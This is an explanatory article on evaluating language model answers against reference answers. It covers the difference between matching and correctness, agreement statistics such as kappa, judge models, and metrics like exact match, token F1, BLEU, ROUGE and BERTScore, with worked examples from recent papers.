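# Reading language model answers next to reference answers: what the comparison can and cannot establish

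## What is compared, and what the reader is shown

One common way to evaluate a language model is to compare its answer with one that someone has already accepted as right. The accepted answer is called the reference answer, or gold answer, and the model's answer is called the candidate answer. The reader is the person or other language model that compares them. The verdict is a match if, given the question, the candidate answer conveys what the reference answer conveys.

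A typical case comes from SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built from OpenAI's older benchmark, SimpleQA. The question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions, agencies, funds and programmes in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and the candidate answer is a full sentence that gives the number as 8,333. The reader, here a language model with written grading instructions, had to find the number in the sentence and decide whether it was close enough to 8,282. SimpleQA's original instructions required agreement to the last significant figure, so the verdict was "incorrect". Haas and colleagues replaced that rule with an accepted range, which for this question was 8,199 to 8,365, or about 1% either side of the reference answer. Under the new rule, the same answer was "correct". Neither set of instructions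 required the reader to find out how many volunteers had actually served.

### Where people read this way

Many papers print a few comparisons as a table of samples. In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) tested how well models write configuration files for continuous integration services, which build and test software automatically after each change. One table puts the task, reference answer and model output in adjacent columns. In one row, the task is to state the configuration version for a service called CircleCI. The reference answer is a single line, "version: 2.1", but the model CodeGemma-7B wrote a whole build job in the syntax of a rival service. A row like this helps readers recognise a kind of error, but it doesn't show how common the error is, because Ghaleb chose it as an illustration.

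Developers also read outputs while they are still building a system or its tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to read transcripts together with the grades, because when an answer is marked as a failure, the grading may be wrong. On the CORE-Bench test, for example, a researcher found that the automatic grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and ran Claude Opus 4.5 in less restrictive surrounding software, the model's score rose from 42% to 95%, with an unknown part of the increase due to the rounding fix.

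Most of this reading happens when researchers grade benchmark answers, and models now do much of it. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Of the 2025 papers, 46% used a judge model, meaning a language model acting as the reader, and 43% used some kind of human evaluation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a judge model. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge model against human judgments.

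Such a check usually covers only a small sample. For *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to give way to its user), four people labelled 48 responses without seeing the judge model's verdicts. On the 35 complete responses where the people reached a majority, the judge model's verdict matched theirs 82.9% of the time. Almost all the mismatches were responses that the people had accepted and the judge model had rejected. Haas and colleagues instead had a judge model grade each response ten times with its randomness turned up, then read by hand the responses whose ten grades disagreed most. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and the candidate answer gave three a minute, which is 180 an hour. Reading the cases with the most disagreement can quickly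 reveal gaps in a grading rule, but it gives no estimate of how often the rule fails.

### Four designs under one name

"Human evaluation" and "we compared the outputs" can each refer to any of four different arrangements. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) lists the parts of an evaluation as the context, the criteria, the reference answer and the generated content. The arrangements differ in which of these the reader sees.

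**Question, reference answer and candidate answer.** This design measures match, meaning whether the candidate answer can stand in for the reference answer under the stated rules. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used it for trivia questions and told human readers to mark like a teacher grading an exam. If the reference answer is "December 20", then "December" is incorrect, but "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the addition is not wrong. Readers also mark underspecified answers incorrect, such as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" when the question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. With these explicit rules, three readers each agreed with the majority verdict about 98.5% of the time on 1,200 answers. Some studies show the reader more. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering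 Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), for example, added the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer.

Grading rules vary even when readers are shown the same material. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a response passed if it contained one of the reference answers, and the annotator did not have to verify anything else in it unless it was nonsensical. If the date were right but the city wrong, "December 20, in Paris" would pass under this rule and fail under the rules of Thakur and colleagues. A reader who sees the reference answer also does not have to grade by it. Ghaleb showed it to the coder (the person assigning verdicts and error labels) but asked whether the model's file was usable, and a valid file that differed from the reference counted as usable. Where the reference was only a fragment or was not a configuration file, the coder judged whether the output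 did what the documentation described, which is closer to judging correctness than to judging whether the output matches the reference.

**The reader sees only the question and the candidate answer, and may look things up.** The reader judges, as far as they can, whether the answer is correct, meaning true and responsive to the question, whatever any reference answer says. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) gave two readers a search engine and 1,490 question-and-answer pairs without telling them which answers were reference answers.

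Reviewers can also rely on their expertise instead of a search engine. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automatic tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each change, and decided whether they would merge it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, which were in effect reference answers, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that 68% to allow for how strict and variable maintainers are. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The process differed somewhat from ordinary code review because the maintainers could not run the tests and may have recognised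 some of the old changes.

**Source text and candidate answer.** Translation is the standard case. The reader compares the model's translation with the original document and judges how faithful it is, and usually also how well it reads. No reference translation is needed. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), MQM and ESA are the de facto standard protocols in the field's annual evaluation campaigns. Under MQM, annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and label the error's category and severity, and a formula turns these marks into a score. Under ESA, they mark errors without categories and then give a score from 0 to 100 themselves. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) shows several translations of the same document on one screen and describes what the scores mean. A score of 85 to 100 means that the meaning is completely conveyed and the text needs little or no proofreading, while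 0 to 20 means that the text would have to be retranslated from scratch.

In a preference rating, the reader sees two candidate answers and no reference answer, then picks the better one or calls a tie. The rating measures only how the two answers compare with each other, so an answer can win even when both are wrong. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Five of the six agreed well enough to serve as the human standard. In 63% of the disagreements between two of those five, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

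The UN Volunteers answer of 8,333 would be judged differently in each arrangement. A reader who sees the reference answer passes or fails it by the tolerance rule. A reader with a search engine might find a UN document that gives 8,333, the reference number, or a third number. A reader given the UN's annual report as source text judges the answer by what is in that report. A reader who compares it with a candidate answer of 9,000, and doesn't know the true number, might choose between them by their phrasing.

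### Notes and counted verdicts

A reader can describe what is wrong with an answer, or sort answers into a few fixed categories to count the results. Anthropic treats these as separate practices. It says that manual review of transcripts builds intuition and catches subtle problems, but has uneven coverage and seldom yields a clear number, while in a systematic study trained raters grade outputs in a structured way.

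Ghaleb recorded errors and judged usability in the same review of 385 configuration files. The error notes came from open coding, in which categories are developed during the reading. The coder began with a short list of error labels, added and merged labels as new discrepancies appeared, and went back over earlier files whenever the list changed. This produced 560 labelled issues in six categories, the largest being misinterpretation of the task (36.1%) and omission (24.1%). Each file was also judged separately as usable, partial or unusable, which gave a usable rate of 41.3%. A second researcher re-read 77 of the files to test how reproducible these verdicts were. Ghaleb reports no such test for the error labels, and cautions that they describe the range of failures, not how often they occur in the models' output.

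The choice of classes affects a count in a way that it does not affect notes. An earlier verdict scale had five points, and readers' verdicts on it sometimes differed widely. With three points, readers disagreed on 11 of the 77 files, always by one step and usually over whether a necessary repair was trivial.

A sample made up only of wrong answers can show what kinds of errors models make, but not how often they make them. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of how models handle text presented as an image, sampled 1,000 answers already marked wrong. GPT-5.2 received each question with its reference answer and the raw response, and proposed a description and a label for the error. People reviewed every proposal and grouped the 415 initial labels into a taxonomy.

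### Agreement between readers

A count means little if a second reader would have produced a different one. Suppose two readers each compare the same 100 candidate answers with their reference answers, with these (invented) results:

| | Reader B: match | Reader B: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: match** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Reader A: no match** | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

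They give the same verdict on 50 + 40 = 90 answers, so the percentage agreement is 90%. But they would sometimes agree even if they handed out verdicts blindly. If A says "match" 60% of the time and B 50% of the time, with no connection between them, both say "match" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of answers and both say "no match" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance alone gives 50% agreement. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses how far the readers got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

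kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance.

Now suppose an easier set of 100 questions, on which both readers say "match" 85 times, both say "no match" 5 times, and they disagree on the other 10. Agreement is again 90%. Each reader says "match" for 90 answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The lower figure reflects a real weakness, because both readers rejected only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected.

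This happened in *FFE-Hallu* (2026), where two native speakers labelled what models had written about Persian idioms as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed more often on Qwen3-235B's outputs (94.0%) than on GPT-4.1's (91.5%), but kappa was lower for Qwen (0.58) than for GPT-4.1 (0.84). By the kappa formula, these figures imply chance agreement of about 86% for Qwen and 47% for GPT-4.1, which suggests that most of Qwen's outputs received the same label.

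Kappa stops being useful when annotators give nearly every item the same label. In one experiment in *ragR* (2026), two annotators judged 30 statements and disagreed on one, yet kappa was 0. One annotator had marked all 30 as supported and the other had marked 29, so the agreement expected by chance was 29/30, the same as their actual agreement. This is why percentage agreement and the raw table belong next to kappa.

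Other measures of agreement are used in the same way as kappa. Krippendorff's alpha can be computed for more than two readers. It was 0.47 for the five people in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, while kappa between pairs of them averaged 0.68 on the answers where both had picked a winner. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from the two readers' pooled rates. They objected that kappa takes each reader's own rate as given, and so only partly penalizes a difference in strictness between the two. In the invented table, switching to pi changes little. The pooled rate of "match" is 55%, so chance agreement is 50.5% and pi is 0.798.

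Neither coefficient shows the direction of the disagreements. In all ten disagreements in the table, B rejects an answer that A accepts, so the model scores 60% with A and 50% with B. High agreement also doesn't make the verdicts true. Two readers who use 8,282 as the reference answer and require every digit to match will agree that 8,333 is wrong, even if that verdict is mistaken.

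## Matching the reference and being correct

The number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 determines whether 8,333 is correct, but the reference answer and the tolerance rule determine whether it matches. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) expresses this difference in symbols, where Q is the question, R is the model's response, and A_Q is the set of all correct answers to Q. A reader who judges correctness checks whether the response is in that set (R ∈ A_Q). A reader who matches checks whether the response is equivalent, in the context of the question, to one particular reference answer, a (R ≡ a given Q).

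Whether a response R matches the reference and whether it is correct are separate questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a model asked to name the largest city in Ohio. The model answered Columbus, which is correct, so R ∈ A_Q. But R does not match the reference list, which named Cleveland, formerly the largest city.

How a reader should label "Columbus" depends on the instructions. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), annotators judged only whether two answers were equivalent, and had to set aside their own knowledge and look nothing up. Under those rules, "no match" is the right verdict. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), reviewers labelled whether the answer was correct and recorded any suspected error in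 the reference separately, so "Columbus" would count as correct, with a note about the reference. They could also call an answer "unjudgeable" if a defect in the question or the reference left no way to tell.

A_Q may not be well defined for a vague question, although Chandak and colleagues assume that it is. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts quiz competitions' rules for accepting answers, and one of its examples is "Where is the Eiffel Tower located?" The answer "Europe" is incorrect if the reference answer is "France", but acceptable if the reference answer is "Europe". "Europe" is true in both cases, but the reader can learn only from the reference answer how precise an answer the question writer wanted. For questions like this one, the reference partly determines which true answers belong in A_Q.

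### From a verdict to a conclusion about correctness

Most people who count matches want to know how many answers are correct. The step from one to the other rests on three premises:

- The reference answer is right (a ∈ A_Q).
- The reference covers every right answer. Anything in A_Q is equivalent to a, or to one of the reference answers if there are several.
- The reader recognises sameness, and so says "match" when R ≡ a and only then.

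Suppose the reader says "match". If the reader recognises sameness, R is equivalent to a. If the reference answer is also right, a is in A_Q, and so is R, because anything equivalent to a correct answer is correct. This holds however many other right answers exist, so it doesn't depend on coverage.

Now suppose the reader says "no match". If the reader recognises sameness, R is not equivalent to the reference answer a. Concluding that R is incorrect also requires every correct answer to be equivalent to the reference answer. This is a much stronger requirement, because it concerns every answer that anyone might give. A false reference answer also fails to meet it, because correct answers are not equivalent to a false one.

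| | Candidate answer is correct | Candidate answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader says "match"** | No error in the verdict | The reference answer is not right, or the reader failed to recognise a difference |
| **Reader says "no match"** | The reference does not cover every right answer (perhaps because it is false), or the reader failed to recognise sameness | No error in the verdict |

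The Ohio question can produce both kinds of error. "Columbus" is correct and doesn't match, while "Cleveland" would match and be incorrect.

A correct reference can also leave something out. Another question from Feng and colleagues is where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference answers name Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. The human annotators accepted the model's answer, "Melbourne", but a judge model that saw only the reference answers rejected it.

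It is easiest to see equivalent answers being missed when a fixed rule compares them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a different rule for each benchmark. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 64 and 64.00 count as the same answer. For MATH, a set of harder problems, the rule standardises the notation and then mostly compares strings of characters, so the fraction 1/2 and the decimal 0.5 don't match. Different answers can also be wrongly matched. In *CFMatch* (2024), classifiers trained to judge equivalence treated "Vietnam War" and "Colonel Charlie Beckwith" as the same answer.

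It isn't always clear which premise has failed. Li and colleagues describe a *Jeopardy!* clue about a fibre-optic instrument that a surgeon could use to look inside you. The expected answer was "laparoscope". The judges ruled a contestant's answer, "endoscope", incorrect during the show, then reversed the ruling. A laparoscope is a kind of endoscope. One could say either that the judges at first missed that the two answers were the same for the purposes of the clue, or that "endoscope" was a different correct answer missing from the list. The choice depends on how loosely one defines the relation ≡. Li and colleagues have a separate rule for responses that are correct but not on the list, and a reader who applies it is judging correctness directly.

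Two failures can also cancel out, when the reference is wrong and the judge model disregards it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and found that judge models often relied on what they had learned in training instead. A judge model that did this with the Ohio question might pass "Columbus" as a match for "Cleveland", and the verdict would fall in the top left cell of the table although two of the premises had failed. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), by contrast, judge models followed a deliberately false solution when grading students' physics answers, and gave some correct answers close to zero because those answers differed from it.

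### How much each verdict is worth

Feng and colleagues estimated how often each inference is wrong. They drew 998 answers to factual questions from EVOUNA, a collection of answers by five systems from 2023 or earlier, with labels that record whether each answer agrees with the references. Two people labelled 400 of these for factual correctness, seeing only the question and the answer and looking up the facts themselves. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.74, and a third person settled the disagreements. After weighting the results to represent the whole sample, Feng and colleagues found that about 4% of the matches were incorrect and about 30% of the mismatches were correct.

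A match was therefore much better evidence of correctness than a mismatch was of error. The sample contained almost equal numbers of matches and mismatches by design, so these rates apply within each verdict and do not give an overall error rate. If a model had 60 matches in 100 answers, about 58 of the matches and 12 of the mismatches would be correct at these rates, so its score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 70%. Other models and question sets will have different rates.

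One remedy is to discard the questions for which the inference is unsafe. Chandak and colleagues wanted to use two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, without showing models the options. Many of the questions make little sense without the options or have several right answers. Two of the researchers rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough to stand alone and on whether it had a single correct answer, not counting paraphrases. They kept the questions that both raters scored 4 or higher on both scales. This left 126 of 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 493 of 800 from MMLU-Pro, where a language model had already removed more than half of the original 12,000.

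Chandak and colleagues treat a match as correct and a mismatch as incorrect on the questions that remain after filtering. The filter makes coverage plausible, but it also changes the mix of subjects, sharply reducing the number of law, psychology and history questions in MMLU-Pro. Filtering does much less to show that the reference answers are right. The questions were so specialised that the graders, even with web search and calculators, could judge a response only by comparing it with the reference.

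### An equivalence that runs one way

The symbol ≡ suggests a relation that holds in both directions, as an equals sign does. Bulian and colleagues argue that the relation a reader needs runs one way only. By their definition, a candidate answer is good in place of the reference answer if it meets two conditions, given the question and the passage that contains the answer:

- It has at least the relevant information that the reference answer has.
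- It adds nothing misleading, and no excessive superfluous information.

A candidate answer that improves on the reference gets full credit. For a question about why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, the reference answer is "location", and the candidate answer is that Warsaw lies on the border of several big floral regions. The candidate can replace the reference, but if the two swapped roles, "location" would fail because it leaves out relevant information. For the same reason, "rain" cannot replace "infrequent rain" in an answer about the weather in Southern California.

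Raters never saw the word "equivalent", because Bulian and colleagues wanted to avoid differing interpretations of it. An early version of the task asked simply whether one answer could stand in for the other, and raters were often confused about the details. In the final version they saw the question, a Wikipedia passage, the reference answer (as the "first answer") and the candidate answer (as the "second answer"), and answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

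1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. If it replaced the first, would someone asking the question learn at least as much, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does the second answer remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

A "yes" to question 1 or question 2 ended the rating. A pair counted as equivalent only if the rater said "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. Raters used the remaining questions to record what was wrong with a related but inadequate answer.

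The candidate answers came from models, dating from 2022 or earlier, that answered questions from the SQuAD reading test by copying short phrases out of the passage. Bulian and colleagues left out every candidate that matched a reference exactly. Raters judged 55% of the remaining pairs equivalent. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84. People can therefore apply the definition consistently to short answers.

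The share of acceptable answers also depended on the model. Among answers to SQuAD's development set that matched no reference exactly, raters accepted about 66% of XLNet's and 67% of Luke's, but only 40% of those from the weaker BiDAF. When a model gets most questions right, a larger share of the answers rejected by exact matching may be acceptable answers that are worded differently.

Two cases from the same data show how the question and the passage affect whether answers count as equivalent under the definition. In the first, the question asks what types of teachers are retiring the most. The reference answer is "secondary school teachers" and the candidate answer is "secondary school". The candidate passes because the question already supplies the word "teachers", so the answer leaves out nothing that the person asking needs. Without the question, the missing word would matter, since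 a school is not a teacher. If the question had been about schools, the two answers would not be equivalent.

In the other case, the question is who the inventor Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, the reference answer is "women", and the candidate answer is "Queen Bees". The two answers share no words, so their token F1 is 0, and most readers who saw only the question and answers would reject the candidate. In the passage, Tesla comments on women's struggle for equality and predicts that "Queen Bees" will run humanity's future, so the candidate means the same as the reference. The case is still awkward for the second rating question, because a person who hadn't read the passage would not learn from "Queen Bees" that Tesla meant women. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 random examples and found that only 2–3% needed a close look at the passage, as this one does.

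Whether two answers match can also depend on the date. If the question is when the last Olympics were, "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent only in June 2022.

"At least as good as the reference" is harder to apply when the candidate is more specific than the reference. One question in *CFMatch* is how oxygenated blood returns to the heart from the lungs. The reference answer is "pulmonary circulation" and the candidate is "pulmonary venous system". *CFMatch* counts the candidate as incorrect because it is too narrow to stand for the whole circulation. But the pulmonary veins carry oxygenated blood from the lungs to the heart, so the candidate is correct, and arguably answers the question better than the reference. A reader who checks only whether the candidate retains everything in the reference will reject it. Bulian and colleagues' definition also requires the reader to judge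 how much of the reference was relevant to the question, which takes some knowledge of anatomy.

The reader also needs to know the subject when a candidate answer adds a detail that the reference lacks, such as a middle name or a more exact date. The reader cannot tell whether the detail is misleading without knowing whether it is true, so matching the answers requires checking part of the candidate directly.

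### When comparing is easier than checking

For most factual questions, judging whether an answer matches the reference is easier than judging whether it is correct, because whoever wrote the reference has already done the work of finding the answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models a judge without a reference as working out its own answer and accepting the candidate if the two agree. Suppose there are k possible answers, the judge's own answer is right with probability c, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers. It then accepts a correct candidate with probability c and an incorrect one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

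With four possible answers and c = 0.7, the judge model accepts 70% of correct candidates and 10% of incorrect ones. If c falls to 1/4, it accepts 25% of each, and its verdicts give no information about which candidates are correct. Chen and colleagues treat the formula as a best case. The judge model and the model under evaluation may have learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes, in which case the judge model will accept more wrong answers.

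A reader can compare an answer with a reference without being able to solve the problem. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with computed results 99.4% of the time when it had the reference answer and 84.9% of the time without it. A reader can also make the comparison without the evidence needed to check the answer directly. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, a judge model compared each answer with the reference without receiving the image. It could check whether two phrases named the same finding, but not whether the finding was present in the image.

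Chen and colleagues limit their argument to questions with a single answer and no rubric or outside evidence. Sometimes there is a quick test that doesn't require solving the problem. An answer in the wrong units, for example, is wrong whatever the right number is.

### When checking is easier than comparing

Some tasks have many correct answers and a simple test for all of them. The simplest example from Chandak and colleagues is "Name an odd number." No list of reference answers could be complete, but anyone can check an answer by dividing it by two.

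Their main example is a request for a graph that contains a cycle. A graph here is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and a cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its starting point without using a line twice. Suppose the reference answer is a triangle and the candidate answer is a square. The square contains a cycle, which a short program can confirm by following the lines until it returns to a point it has already visited. But the square is not the same graph as the triangle, so a reader who only checks whether the two answers match will reject it.

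Even recognising the same graph can be difficult. Two people may number the points or lay out the lines differently, and the reader must then find out whether some renumbering turns one graph into the other, which is the graph isomorphism problem. Chandak and colleagues call it NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems, but nobody has proved that, and most specialists do not expect it to be true. A reader who could solve graph isomorphism instantly would still reject the square, because one reference graph does not cover all the right answers.

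Some benchmarks therefore test membership in A_Q directly. *MathConstruct* (2025) asks for mathematical objects with certain properties and uses a program to check those properties. In one problem, the program accepts any matrix that has the required dimensions, a zero diagonal, positive entries everywhere else and rank at most 3. For puzzles with several solutions, *BeyondBench* (2025) lists every valid solution in advance and accepts any response on the list. The reference answers are then guaranteed to include every correct one, but this is possible only when the solutions are few enough to list.

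Two programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common, so running a generated program is more useful than comparing its text with a reference program. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) compares answers to factual questions with reference answers, but runs generated programs against the test cases that come with each problem. Test cases cover only some of what a program should do, so passing them doesn't prove that a program is correct. METR's maintainers turned down many code changes that had passed the automatic tests.

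A new proof may have no reference to be compared with. In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as Howlett reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026). The conjecture says that in any graph without a bridge (a line whose removal would cut off part of the graph), one can choose cycles that together use every line exactly twice. A proof can be checked step by step without a reference, and *ai solves 50 year old maths problem in one hour* links to a version that OpenAI published in Lean, a language that lets a computer do the checking. People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the conjecture they had in mind. Even if an older proof had existed, comparison with it would have been a poor test, since two valid proofs of the same theorem may have no steps in common.

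Feng and colleagues combined matching and direct checking in a grader called FactForm. A candidate that matches a reference normally passes. If it doesn't match, a judge model compares it with a short note of facts from Wikipedia. The search for those facts uses only the question, so the candidate answer cannot influence what it finds. On answers that EVOUNA's labels had rejected, FactForm's error, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for three judge models that had only the references. On answers that the labels had accepted, the best of those judge models had a lower error than FactForm (0.192 compared with 0.244). The direct check also made mistakes. One question asked which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength is a gale. The reference answer was 8, but FactForm accepted 9 because its note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and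 9.

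## Correct answers in different words, and what automatic metrics make of them

Before language models could compare answers, researchers mostly used formulas to do it, and many still do. Li and colleagues looked at 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 in which researchers trained question-answering models, and found that 12 used exact match or token F1. A formula takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. But it compares words or characters, so it can give a low score to an answer that means the same as the reference in different words, or a high score to one that means something else in similar words.

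### Exact match and token F1

Exact match scores a candidate answer 1 if it equals one of the reference answers and 0 if it doesn't. A program normalises both texts before comparing them. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of recall failures in language models, follows the steps that came with the SQuAD reading test: change everything to lower case, delete punctuation and articles, and reduce repeated spaces to one. "The Eiffel Tower." then matches "eiffel tower". In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, the program only changes the case and trims the ends of the text, so the two would not match.

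Token F1 gives partial credit. Tokens are roughly words, and the formula, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it, is:

F1 = 2 × (tokens in common) / (tokens in candidate + tokens in reference)

The score combines precision (the share of the candidate's tokens that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's tokens that are in the candidate). If there are several reference answers, the highest score counts.

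One question asks about Southern California's weather. The reference answer is "infrequent rain" and the candidate answer is "rain". They share one token, out of one in the candidate and two in the reference, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67, even though the candidate is wrong. Another question asks how far researchers expect sea levels to rise by 2100. The reference answer is "50–140 cm" and the candidate is "0.5–1.4 m". Each has two tokens and they share none, so F1 is 2 × 0 / (2 + 2) = 0, although the two ranges are identical.

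These two pairs and the next three in the table come from Bulian and colleagues. The last two come from Li and colleagues, who judge them by quiz rules that require exact dates.

| Question | Reference answer | Candidate answer | Token F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What else is typical of the weather in Southern California? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| How much will sea levels rise from 1990 to 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
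| How are NP and co-NP commonly believed to be related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | No |
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| Did Tesla graduate from the university? | no | He never graduated from the university | 0 | Yes |
| Who is the president of the US in 2023? | Joe Biden | Joseph Biden | 0.5 | Yes |
| When did Joe Biden become president? | Jan 20, 2021 | 2021 | 0.5 | No |

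Exact match gives all seven candidates 0, which is correct for three of them. Some researchers turn F1 into a yes-or-no verdict by choosing a cut-off, as in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, but no cut-off separates the right answers from the wrong ones in this table. The highest score belongs to a wrong answer, and any cut-off low enough to accept "Napoleon" would also accept the other six.

The table shows selected hard cases. On their full test set, Bulian and colleagues found that token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 agreed with human raters on 76% of pairs, and on 83% after they tuned the cut-off. The set contains no exact matches, so exact match rejected every pair and agreed with raters only on the 55% that they also rejected. Bulian and colleagues also warn against reading F1 as a scale of correctness on which 0.6 is twice as good as 0.3. Raters accepted a sizeable share of answers at every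 F1 level above zero.

Averages over a whole test can look better than the individual verdicts. For the model Luke on SQuAD, exact match gave 89.8%, token F1 gave 95.0% and human raters gave 96.8%. Each question had three reference answers on average, and with only one, Luke's F1 fell to 87.3%, although its answers had not changed. SQuAD is also an easy setting for word matching, because its answers are short and copied from the passage.

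Models that answer in full sentences lose more points. If the reference answer is "Sweden", the answer "Sweden" gets an F1 of 1, but "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40, or 0.50 if the scoring program removes "The" first. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), which gives this example, tested GPT-4o-mini on the same questions about long conversations with three different prompts. Its average F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% or 52.9% depending on the prompt, and the paper attributes the whole difference to how wordy the answers were. A difference in F1 between two papers may therefore be due to their prompts.

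Exact match usually errs only by rejecting answers that agree with the reference in different words. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) scored 171,228 answers by exact match and with a judge model. The judge model accepted every answer that matched exactly and a further 32% of all answers that didn't. Exact match can therefore serve as a lower bound on how many answers agree with the reference, but the bound can be very loose.

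Normalisation also depends on the language. The official program for the multilingual test MKQA deletes Spanish and Arabic articles as well, and splits Chinese and Japanese into single characters. *On the Tip of the Tongue* therefore warns against comparing F1 for Chinese and Japanese with F1 for the other languages.

### Metrics for longer texts

Translations and summaries almost never match a reference word for word, so researchers in those fields count smaller overlaps. BLEU, a machine translation metric, compares n-grams, which are runs of n words. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. A penalty lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

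ROUGE comes from summarisation and puts more weight on how much of the reference the candidate covers. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "The court rejected the appeal on Friday" (an invented sentence):

| Candidate | 1-word runs | 2-word runs | 3-word runs | 4-word runs | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
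|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court accepted the appeal on Friday | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| On Friday judges turned the appeal down | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 | 0.29 |

The first candidate reports the opposite of what happened but scores much higher on both metrics. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, or adjust the zeros, so that one paraphrase doesn't reduce the score to zero, and they usually multiply the score by 100. A related metric, chrF, compares runs of characters, so it gives some credit for different forms of the same word, such as "reject" and "rejected".

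Other metrics try to compare meanings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) describe two of them in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs words from the two texts by how similar their embeddings are, and computes precision, recall and F1 from the similarities. COMET-22 is a learned metric, trained on human ratings. It takes the source text, the translation and the reference, and predicts the score a person would give.

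An embedding metric can give credit for a synonym, but it may also score "accepted" and "rejected" as similar, because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences. BERTScore values also tend to fall in a narrow range. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of models taking Greek school exams, average BERTScores ranged only from 64% to 71% across models and tests. Llama-8B got 65.7% on one exam and Gemma-4-26B got 69.4% on another. On those same exams, a judge model gave them 30.8% and 83.5%. The judge was a little lenient, but a reader could not infer a difference that large from a four-point gap in BERTScore.

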